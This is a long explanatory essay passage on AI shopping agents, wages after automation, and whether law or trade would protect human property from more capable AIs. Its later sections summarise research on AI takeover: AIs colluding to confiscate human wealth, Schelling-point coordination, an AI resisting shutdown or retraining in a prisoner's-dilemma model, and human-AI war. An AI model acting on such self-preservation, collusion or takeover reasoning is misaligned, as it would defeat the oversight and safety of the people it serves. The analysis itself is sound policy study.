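Amazon has had mixed success in court in trying to keep agents out of its store. It sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from the store under anti-hacking laws, but an appeals court lifted the ban in August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is the user's tool. In September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*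 (2026) reports.

But the ruling is narrow, and Smith noted that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. Amazon relied on those terms when it blocked Muse in September. It also said that Muse appeared to store customers' login details, according to CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*. A judge has dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

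One point of dispute was that Comet did not tell Amazon when an agent was in use. A store that can't recognise agents can't block them or charge them more. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help stores keep out dangerous software but also make price discrimination easier. Competition offers some protection, since a store that treats agents badly may lose their users to one that welcomes agents.

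Amazon wants shoppers to use its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, rather than Meta's Muse. More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past year, while Muse has about 10 million users in the US and Canada, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that US customers who shop through the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may not be the cause, since people may be more likely to use it for large purchases. Still, a store's assistant has little reason to send a customer to a cheaper store.

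### Agents that never give way

Most people don't push every negotiation to the limit, because they worry about their reputation, dislike confrontation or think a fair price is good enough. An article in IPS Journal warns that autonomous agents could remove this restraint. A developer could train an agent to accept only the best possible price, and the other side could not persuade it to settle for less. If the bicycle dealer had no other customers, he might have to accept $61 from such an agent, because he would still make a $1 profit.

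The danger grows when both sides have agents like this. Suppose each side's agent can be tough or soft. Two soft agents split the $40 surplus equally, a tough agent gets $30 against a soft one, and two tough agents never reach a deal. In one equilibrium, each side chooses a tough agent half the time. A quarter of negotiations then fail, and each side gains $15 on average instead of the $20 it would get if both agents were soft. A side that could prove its agent would never give way might get $30, so each side has a reason to want one.

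Competition weakens this threat. If the first dealer's agent refuses to go below $90, the buyer can go to the second dealer. Stubbornness helps mainly when the other side cannot deal with anyone else, as when neighbours dispute the position of a fence.

The experiments have not yet produced the tireless hard bargainers feared in IPS Journal. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Zhu and colleagues found that weak agents acting for buyers were especially likely to keep bargaining until time ran out, often after the seller had stated its lowest price. OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices, but its toughness led it to close fewer sales than average. However, none of these models had training aimed solely at winning negotiations, and a company that added such training might get different results.

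IPS Journal prefers AI that advises people and leaves the decision to them. The AI could still recommend a ruthless offer, but a human would have to make it. Inattentive customers would benefit less from this arrangement, because they need an agent to handle matters they don't deal with themselves.

### Protecting people with weaker agents

Giving everyone a comparable agent may not remove the imbalance. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out that a user's advantage depends on how many agents she can run as well as on how good they are. A firm could send hundreds of agents to look for the best supplier while a household sends one. Sharp and colleagues expect that basic agents will be widely available but that people who can pay will have better ones or more of them.

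A basic agent may be good enough for many purchases. In the bicycle example, raising the buyer's share of the surplus from 30% to 50% saves her $8, while finding the second dealer and checking his bicycle saves her at least $23. A free agent that reliably compares offers would therefore protect her better than an expensive one that only haggles well. Comparing offers does not help when there is only one seller, or only one hospital in town.

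*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions proposals for publicly available baseline services and for credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would keep a weak agent away from a much stronger one, but they might also rule out the cheapest seller. For example, if the second dealer used a top model, the buyer would lose that option and pay $88 again.

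People could leave a bad agent more easily if their data were portable. An agent that has worked for someone for years has a record of her sizes, her allergies and the brands she returned. If she can't take this record with her, a better agent has to start without it, so she may stay with the old one. She also needs the new agent to work with the shops and banks she uses. Sharp and colleagues note that the companies controlling these connections can decide who benefits from agents, and that open standards would reduce their power.

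Even a capable agent may serve someone other than its user. The law generally requires a human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, to be loyal to the client, and a similar duty could apply to the companies that provide AI agents. It might require them to disclose commissions, keep the user's budget secret and follow her instructions on how hard to bargain. The last requirement matters because a model that tends toward balanced deals gives away its user's money, whether or not she wants it to. The Perplexity ruling treats the assistant as a tool and leaves open whether the company could be liable for what the assistant does in other contexts.

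Users would struggle to enforce such a duty themselves, since they rarely see what another agent would have achieved. A regulator or consumer group could do what Anthropic did and send different agents to buy and sell the same goods. Publishing the prices would show people which agents bargain badly, and the developers of those agents would risk losing customers.

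## What humans can earn by trading with more capable AIs

A good agent can get its owner a fair price for whatever she sells, but most people have little to sell except their work. Even if AIs become better at all of that work, people might still be paid to do some of it, because two parties can gain from trade when one is better at everything. Economists have long known this, but they are less sure that the weaker party would gain enough to live on. Suppose for now that human property is safe, so that AIs and their owners can get things from people only by paying for them.

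### Why a worse cook still gets paid

Suppose a machine can produce either 1,000 furniture designs or 100 meals in an hour, while a human can produce 1 design or 2 meals. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only half a design. The designs given up are the opportunity cost of the meal. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than others can, so the human has one in meals.

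Both sides gain if a meal trades for between 0.5 and 10 designs. At 4 designs a meal, a human who spends an hour cooking two meals gets 8 designs instead of the one she could have made herself. The machine's owner gives 8 designs for the two meals, which is fewer than the 20 the machine could have made in the time it would need to cook them.

If one company owned all the machines, it could offer barely more than half a design per meal. Rival owners would outbid each other for the cook, up to 10 designs per meal. The price can't go higher, because the owners would then have their machines cook instead. Competition between AI owners therefore gets humans the best price in the range.

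### The wage ceiling

The cook takes an hour to make two meals, which a machine can make in 72 seconds (0.02 hours). Nobody will pay her more for that hour than 72 seconds of machine time costs. If machines are scarce and one rents for $1,000 an hour, she can earn at most $20 an hour. But a rent that high attracts new suppliers, who keep adding machines until the rent is close to the cost of building and running one. If that cost is $1 an hour, she can earn at most two cents an hour.

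| Rent of a machine-hour | Price of a machine-made meal | Most a human hour can earn | Hours of work to pay for a $10 room |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $20 | half an hour |
| $100 | $1 | $2 | 5 |
| $1 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 500 |

In every row, an hour's pay buys two meals or 20 designs, because competition between suppliers lowers prices and the wage ceiling in the same proportion. The cook has trouble paying for things that machines can't make more of, such as the land under her room.

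The table also leaves out ingredients. Suppose the ingredients for a meal cost 45 cents when a machine cooks and 50 cents when a human does, because she wastes a little more. At a rent of $1,000, this difference hardly matters. At a rent of $1, the machine's meal costs 46 cents, which is less than her ingredients alone, so nobody would hire her even if she worked for nothing. She still has a comparative advantage if one counts only hours, but she can no longer earn anything from it.

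*What about the horses*, an essay defending the value of human work, reports that some critics agree that human work will keep some value but expect it to pay less than it costs to stay alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that this could happen. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory of comparative advantage does not predict the level of wages or the number of jobs.

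### Whether machines stay scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than humans at everything. He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because computing power will always be limited. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth of medical work. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the medical work goes to the human.

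The ceiling does not lower this doctor's pay. The AI could do her work in a fifth of an hour, but that time is worth $400 in engineering, and her work is worth only $200. Her position depends on there always being more engineering work worth $2,000 an hour. If suppliers add compute until the best remaining use of another AI hour is worth only $50, replacing her would cost $10.

Some readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for his argument to work. Smith replied that abundant AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and so keeps increasing its opportunity cost. His reply works only if supply can't keep up with demand. People today use vastly more artificial light than they did in 1800, yet an hour of it costs far less, because producers found cheaper ways to make more.

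Supply may indeed have trouble keeping up. Smith cites Rock's Law, according to which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In their *Discussion* of a paper on work after full automation, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. By one estimate, better algorithms did as much for language models from 2014 to 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have done. Better algorithms lower the wage ceiling even if no one builds another chip, because replacing an hour of human work then takes less machine time.

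The effect on people also depends on what limits the supply of AI. A shortage of chip factories holds back AI without depriving people of anything they need to live, but if energy or land is scarce, AI owners could outbid people for it. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he wrote that this was the real economic danger and called for laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. Such laws could help workers by leaving them more of both and by keeping machine time scarce enough to support wages, but they would also make everything that AI produces more expensive.

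### What two models predict for wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task humans can. The economy makes one product from many tasks that complement each other, as cooking and washing up do in a restaurant. Humans can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a level of complexity that rises over time. In a task that both can do, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour.

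Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the whole economy more productive, which raises the pay for tasks that only humans can do, but it also crowds people into fewer of those tasks, which lowers it. Eventually, so few are left that some people have to take work that machines can also do, where they earn no more than a machine. Other employers then don't need to pay more either, so all wages fall to that level. This happens when

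K/L ≤ Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. In one example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages start to fall when Φ is about 83%. By the time it reaches 91%, they have lost about 85% of their value. Wages can therefore collapse before machines can do everything.

Investment works against this, because more machines per person make the remaining human tasks more valuable. With Korinek and Suh's values, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the supply of human-only tasks never runs out, but automation removes a constant 1% of it each year, wages grow by 2% a year. Wages grow fastest when automation removes 9% a year, and they collapse when it removes more than 18%.

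If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines will reach it, and wages will collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulated two versions of this, with full automation after 20 years and after five years. In the five-year version, wages collapsed after about three years. Their figures imply that wages fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, or by nearly two-thirds, while output ends up growing by 18% a year.

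Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can replicate any kind of human work, that compute grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Under these assumptions, people earn at most the value of the compute that would replace them, as the cook does.

That value stays above zero in Restrepo's model. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to compute, so each extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output. Wages therefore level off while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the economy's compute could eventually reach 10^54. The brains of 8 billion people together would add less than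 10^28.

Some jobs may stay entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or crafts. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside humans, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Wages for that work stay below the ceiling, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate it.

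Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing what people produced before AGI, a competitive market would already have moved them there. They must therefore earn at least as much in the AI economy as they would in that zone.

This appears to conflict with Korinek and Suh only because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. So wages could be no lower than in a world without machines but still much lower than today's. Thompson and colleagues also consider it unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

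The zone would also need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that it would have to compete with AI for them. He replies that AI could help expand the supply, and that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise. But people who own none of these resources would get only the wages. Korinek and Suh ran a simulation in which a resource in fixed supply accounts for 10% of all income. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks were never automated.

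Technological progress could make wages grow again. When Korinek and Suh let AI automate research as well in their simulation, wages rose faster and faster, though they expect fixed resources to slow this growth eventually. Their model assumes that new knowledge makes both people and machines more productive, but some advances improve only machines. A better chip doesn't help a cook make meals, for example, whereas a better oven might let her make four an hour instead of two.

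### Horses, ants and poor countries

The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Albrecht's *You are not a horse*. By 1960, only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left. In a comment on *What about the horses*, a reader explains that trains at first made horses more productive, perhaps because horses were needed to haul goods to the station. Engines later took over this work too. Wages also rise and then fall in Korinek and Suh's model, where machines complement human work until they can replace nearly all of it.

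Horses also show that a comparative advantage does not guarantee survival. A horse that earns $3 a day but costs $4 in oats, stabling and care is not worth keeping, even if hauling is what it does best. Smith thinks city land and human attention mattered more than food, since both had more profitable uses once cars arrived. Human workers could also come to earn less than it costs to support them.

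But humans, unlike horses, can own machines and change laws, and they have no owner who decides whether to keep them. They also have many more kinds of work to turn to, while horses, as Albrecht says, basically had one job.

People who expect AIs to ignore humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, but humans don't hire them because the two can't communicate. She estimates that a colony of a million ants might clean a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. Light cleaning by a human costs around $35 an hour, so if the job took a human half an hour, it would be worth paying the ants up to $17.50, well above the cost of feeding them.

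Being weak therefore doesn't rule out earning a good living from trade. AIs can already talk to humans, so the communication obstacle Grace identifies doesn't apply. However, ants are cheap to feed and can reach places humans can't, whereas advanced AIs may be able to do everything humans can, at a lower cost. Grace expects that humans might still have niche uses for a while. She adds that even unskilled creatures can offer to get out of the way. An AI would pay for that only if it couldn't push them aside.

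Trade between countries is the textbook example of comparative advantage. Bangladesh can sell shirts to Switzerland even if Swiss workers would sew them faster, because those workers earn more making medicines. A less productive country can gain from this trade, though its wages usually stay low. The comparison with AI is weaker because Switzerland, unlike AI developers, can't make another million workers whenever shirts become expensive. Simple models of comparative advantage assume a fixed number of workers, a point made in the comment on the horse essay.

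Poor people can also lose local resources to richer buyers elsewhere. Smith mentions that cash crops are thought to have worsened an Indian famine that killed millions in the late 1800s. Farmland went to whatever paid best, which was not necessarily food for local people. AI owners might similarly pay more for a town's electricity than its residents can afford.

### Work that people want from people

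The wage ceiling applies only if buyers accept a machine's work as a substitute. Chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades, yet people still watch humans play. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, considers whether such a "relational sector" will stay scarce.

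Pay for this kind of work can grow with the economy. If people spend 5% of their income on things they want from humans, human workers receive 5% of all income, however many machines there are. With an average income of $1 million, that would be $50,000 per person. At 0.1%, it would be only $1,000, and in fields like sport a few stars would probably get most of the money.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is very strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for humans, such as that of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. But keeping human judges might become hard to justify if AI judges were clearly fairer, and people might find it hard to tell robot priests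 from human ones.

### Income without wages

A government could also support wages by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh simulated this for the 20-year scenario, with the slowdown starting in year 14. Wages kept growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produced only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Letting machines do the work and giving people a share of what they produce would sacrifice less output.

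Suppose income is $75,000 per person, of which $50,000 comes from wages. If output grew by 18% a year, it would reach $1 million per person in about 16 years. Suppose wages fell to $18,000 in the meantime, about the drop that Korinek and Suh's figures imply. A 5% tax on the other $982,000, shared equally, would give each person about $49,000. With wages, each person would have about $67,000, more than the $50,000 they used to earn from work, although land might cost much more by then.

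In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make most people vastly better off even if wages fall below subsistence, because people also have investments and other income. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in promoting this view. Their argument hardly applies to people without savings unless they receive transfers. Korinek and Suh's model can't show this problem because its single household owns all the capital and so grows richer as its wages collapse.

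Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, points out that today's tax systems assume people have income from work, so governments would have to rebuild their finances to pay for such a plan. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power. Workers might then need transfers after losing much of their influence over whether they get them.

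What people earn also depends on what they own. Competition between AI suppliers reduces the profit on each machine, and Korinek and Suh expect compute to eventually earn no more than other capital, though it may earn a great deal at first. Land and minerals are different, because competitors can't make more of them. In Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of such resources keep a constant share of income as the economy grows. A public fund would therefore be safer if it held land and mineral rights as well as shares in AI companies.

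## Whether a shared law would protect human property

A public fund that owns land and AI shares can support people only as long as nobody takes them away, and the same is true of private savings. Taking a party's property without its consent, by force or by changing the rules, is called expropriation. If AIs become much more capable than people and no longer need human work, people will need some protection against expropriation that doesn't depend on their abilities or their work.

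In 2009 Robin Hanson proposed that law could protect human property. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would want in future, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop accepted very capable robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main point. People who had to move to another country would want cheap goods, demand for their skills and little risk of robbery. They wouldn't look for stupid, sickly inhabitants or choose the country by a survey of its values.

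Hanson expects that humans could live among far more capable AIs much as retirees live in a foreign country. A retired British couple with a flat in Portugal may produce nothing their neighbours need, but they keep the flat because the Portuguese rely on the same courts and land register to keep their own homes. If the AIs keep the peace with humans under the law they use among themselves, Hanson argues, human savings could pay for a comfortable life, though not a central place in the economy.

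A small share of total wealth might be enough for humans. Suppose humans own 5 units of wealth out of 100. If total wealth grows to 100,000 and the human share drops to 0.05%, humans own 50 units, ten times as much as before. The AIs' values would matter less in such a world. If an AI cared only about finding prime numbers, its human neighbours would lose little as long as it paid for its land and electricity.

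The retired couple's neighbours have reason to support a law that protects owners who can't defend themselves, because the neighbours will grow old too and may have elderly parents. Humans among AIs might lack this protection, since an AI will never become human. But this year's strongest AI could be among the weaker ones in three years, so it also has some reason to support such a law.

### Why strong agents might protect weak ones

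Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain AIs much more powerful than humans, but later partly changed her mind. She begins with one powerful AI and one person. Taking the person's property pays if

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the person would produce with it

Suppose a field is worth $1,000 to an AI, driving its owner away costs $200, and the owner would grow vegetables worth $300. The AI gains more by taking the field than by leaving the owner to farm it. This could become normal soon after AIs overtake humans, since AIs would find better uses for the land and cheaper ways to seize it.

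Grace points out that this calculation leaves out all the other agents. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and constant conflict harms everyone. A large group can avoid this by committing in advance to side with whoever is attacked. An AI that tries to seize the field then has to fight all the others, which costs far more than $200.

An AI that wants to break this commitment must recruit enough partners to overpower the rest, and any AI it approaches might report the plot. Among 19 equally strong AIs, it needs nine partners for a majority. If each has a 1% chance of reporting the plot, it can recruit all nine in secret about 91% of the time. Among 1,001 AIs, it needs 500 partners, and its chance of recruiting them all in secret drops below 1%. AIs may be able to coordinate more easily than people, which would improve its chances.

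In Grace's account, powerless humans can still be safe if power is spread among many agents who uphold the law. An agent stronger than all the others combined needs no partners, so the law can't restrain it. Three agents that are together as strong as everyone else would also find it easier to organise a takeover than millions would.

Grace considers whether human societies are stable for reasons that AIs might not share, such as compassion and conformity. One test is how people treat groups that most of them would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. These groups often fare badly, and majorities can steal from them under the guise of justice. Grace thinks these groups usually still do much better than they would without law, but she had not studied the question closely.

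### Nineteen AIs and a small human estate

The other force that holds the group together is each member's interest in not being the next victim. Suppose 19 equally powerful AIs own 5 units of wealth each, or 95 in total, and humans own 5. If the AIs confiscate the human property and divide it equally, each gets 5/19, or about 0.26 units. But the precedent may add to the risk that an AI later loses its own 5 units. If the added risk is r, confiscation stops paying when

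5r > 0.26, which means r is more than about 5%

With an added risk of 10%, each AI expects to lose 0.5 units, nearly twice what it gained.

The risk could be substantial because a second confiscation would be far more profitable. Any ten of the AIs could rob the other nine and gain about 4.7 units each, 18 times what they got from the humans. If the sides form at random, each AI has a 9 in 19 chance of being a victim. The first confiscation would therefore give each AI an added 5% risk of being robbed if it made a second only about 11 percentage points more likely.

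However, this calculation includes an AI's chance of being robbed but not its chance of robbing others. On average the gains and losses cancel out, so an AI that doesn't mind risk should worry only about what the conflict would destroy. Suppose a second confiscation would start a war that destroys 50 of the 100 units, an average loss of 2.6 units per AI. The first confiscation would then leave an AI worse off on average if it raised the probability of such a war by more than 10 percentage points. An AI that would rather keep 5 units than gamble on 10 or nothing would be more cautious.

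The temptation also depends on how much humans own:

| Human share of all wealth | Each AI's gain, relative to what it already owns |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is also roughly the added risk at which confiscation stops being worthwhile, if one counts only losses. An AI that could double its wealth by robbing humans might accept a large risk, while one that could add only a thousandth to it would have little reason to accept any. Human property might therefore be in most danger early on, when AIs are already strong enough to take it and humans still own a large share of all wealth.

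### A clear line between humans and AIs

*The case for AI property rights* uses the same reasoning to argue that AIs should own property under existing law, because they would then have a reason not to undermine that law. The essay cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller initially supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including some in his own congregation. The essay concludes that property rights depend more on the logic of coordination than on innate human values.

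Niemöller's life also shows a weakness in this protection, since he did not object while he thought the persecution would stop short of people like him. AIs could likewise judge that confiscation would stop at humans. If all 19 AIs see humans as a special case, confiscating human property might add only one percentage point to each AI's risk of losing its own. Each AI would then gain 0.26 units, against an expected loss of 0.05.

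AIs that share a legal system with humans might be able to take human property without making their own less safe. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, to leave their homes on the West Coast. Many lost farms and businesses. Most other Americans' property stayed about as safe as before, because the victims belonged to a group that everyone could identify.

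Grace warns that such a line also makes it easier for AIs to conspire. If every AI expects the others to side with AIs against humans, they can act together without sending risky secret messages. Game theorists call an option a Schelling point if it is obvious enough for people to settle on without communicating. For example, two people who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock.

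Grace therefore recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs by having many different kinds of AIs, as well as combinations of humans and machines, and encouraging trade and friendship between them. She thinks separate laws for humans and AIs would be a terrible start. Mixed ownership might also help. If humans own 60% of a company and AIs own 40%, anyone who wants to seize only the human part must first find out who owns each share, and AI shareholders may lose money in the process.

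### Many takers and no law

If the law breaks down, rivalry among AIs could make things worse for humans. The economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits with a bandit who settles and rules. A roving bandit takes everything because he won't be back for the next harvest, while a settled one leaves farmers enough to keep planting and protects them from other thieves so he can tax them again next year. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who suppressed thieves and defeated a large roving army in the early 20th century. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

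A simple model shows how several takers can hurt a producer even if they all stay. Suppose a farmer's output is

100 × (1 − T)

where T is the total share that others take from her. She works less as T rises. A single ruler gets 100 × T × (1 − T), which is highest when T is 50%. The farmer then produces 50 units, and she and the ruler get 25 each.

Now four rulers can each tax the same farmer. When one raises his rate, she produces less, and the other three bear most of the loss. In equilibrium, each takes 20% of her output, so she produces only 20 units and keeps 4.

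| Takers | Total tax rate | Output | Takers' combined income | Left for the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 67% | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 | 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 91% | 9 | 8 | 0.8 |

Even the four rulers end up with less in total than a single ruler would. Four bakeries would have to cut their prices to attract this farmer, but she can't refuse to deal with the rulers. Competition would help her if each ruler controlled a separate territory and she could move to the one with the lowest tax.

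The model also explains why a settled ruler might not protect retired humans, whose work has lost its value. He limits his tax on farmers because they would otherwise work less. Taxing land doesn't shrink it, so a ruler who needs nothing from its owners has no such reason to leave them any of its income. Olson's settled bandit could therefore be as dangerous to retired humans as a roving one.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

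In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explore how trade could give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace. They start from current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A developer has reason to replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% if it can get one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that expects this has reason to resist, since it can't pursue its current goals once the developer shuts it down or retrains it. Governments would probably side with the developer, so the AI might come to treat all humans as a threat.

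Their model has two players, humans and AIs. "Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs don't attack | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If humans are peaceful, attacking gives the AIs 5,000 instead of 3,000. If humans attack, it gives the AIs 1,000 instead of nothing. The same holds for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful.

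Legal penalties would not deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be shut down might help, but only under certain payoffs. Suppose humans are still allowed to make AIs work for them. AIs must then get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer using the AIs to leaving them alone. With 5,000 to divide, giving AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 would satisfy both conditions. If a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no division does. Humans might also revoke the right later, since they give something up by granting it.

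Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce this kind of trade, and each trade benefits both sides. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

In the model, each trade earns each side 3 units, and the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001 units, more than an attack would have brought. This gives humans a reason to respect the AIs' rights, and AIs a reason to leave humans able to trade.

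Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings concern groups of people with similar abilities, and trade didn't prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914.

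### How much the trade has to be worth

The figure of 1,667 rounds holds only if future gains count as much as present ones. If they count for less, trade can't outweigh an attack merely by going on long enough, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just mean more rounds. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At an interest rate of 5% a year, daily trades would be worth about 22,400 and monthly trades only about 740. A different payoff per trade would change these numbers.

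The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned by trading. A real attacker could keep its earlier gains and might capture the other side's too, so only the prospect of future trade can deter it. If each round brings a 0.1% chance that AIs stop needing anything from humans, the expected value of future trade is about 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking, even for an AI that values future gains as much as present ones.

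Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade does not remove the bad equilibrium. If each side expects the other to attack, both still attack. Let V be the value of continued trade and q the probability that the other side stays peaceful. Trading is better than attacking if

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

When V is 5,001, a side must be more than 99.9% sure that the other is peaceful. The threshold falls to 50% when V is 6,000 and to about 17% when V is 10,000. Large gains from trade therefore make peace depend much less on trust. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to be very large, and they recommend granting the rights before AIs become dangerous, to signal that humans mean to cooperate.

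*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests giving autonomy to AIs that explicitly ask for it, with the long-term aim of letting them own themselves and make contracts. The post acknowledges that rewarding signs of misalignment with legal rights looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

AIs could use their new wealth to become so powerful that they no longer need peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. They suggest the law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight or from investing in weapons and political influence. An AI with property also has something to lose, so a court could fine it. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, since an AI can copy itself far faster than humans can raise children.

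They argue that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, because without rights the model predicts war anyway. This argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma accurately describing the starting point. If humans could have kept control of an AI without granting it rights, letting it accumulate wealth might create a new danger.

The argument also fails if AIs can win a war with almost no losses, or if human labour loses its value to them. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep humans useful for a long time, especially if AIs are short of computer chips. But if AIs are short of energy, they would have a reason to seize the energy people use. Humans could make war more damaging to AIs by preparing to destroy the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing that production would hurt AIs badly, while people could manage with simpler computers.

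Hanson's retirees don't need to sell anything, so his argument could still hold if humans no longer worked. His argument requires many AIs that could lose property to each other, whereas the trade model treats all AIs as one player and would apply even with a single AI. The two arguments also favour different laws. Rules that allow humans but not AIs to reproduce freely and keep secrets may reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but they make the kind of legal distinction between humans and AIs that Grace wants to avoid.

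### Promises between sides whose power is changing

Humans and AIs might agree to share resources but still be unable to trust each other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this problem with a standard model of bargaining between states. Suppose the two sides have 100 units a year to divide. A war would permanently destroy 20% of this income, and the winner would get the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 40 units a year to each. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 is therefore better for both than war.

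Now suppose that after one year the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%. War would then be worth 72 units a year to them, so humans could keep at most 28. Over 11 years, the choices for humans look like this:

| Course | Human income over 11 years |
|---|---|
| Equal division every year | 550 |
| War now | 440 on average |
| Everything in the first year, then 28 a year | 380 |

Humans and the AIs would both be better off with an equal division than with war. But the AIs will have a reason to break that agreement after a year, and nobody can make them keep it. Even if the AIs gave humans everything in the first year, humans would expect to gain more from war now. The AIs can work this out, so they have a reason to attack first.

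Goldstein calls this a commitment problem. He compares it to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a rival before it became stronger. He expects the problem to be severe with AI because capabilities may improve suddenly, particularly if AIs help design their successors. Limiting how fast capabilities grow would make promises easier to keep. But a deal that allowed AIs a little self-improvement would itself shift power towards them.

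War is also more likely if the sides disagree about who would win. If the AIs put their chance of winning at 70% and humans put theirs at 60%, the AIs will demand at least 56 units and humans at least 48. No division of 100 units can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Better tests of these capabilities would help reduce the disagreement.

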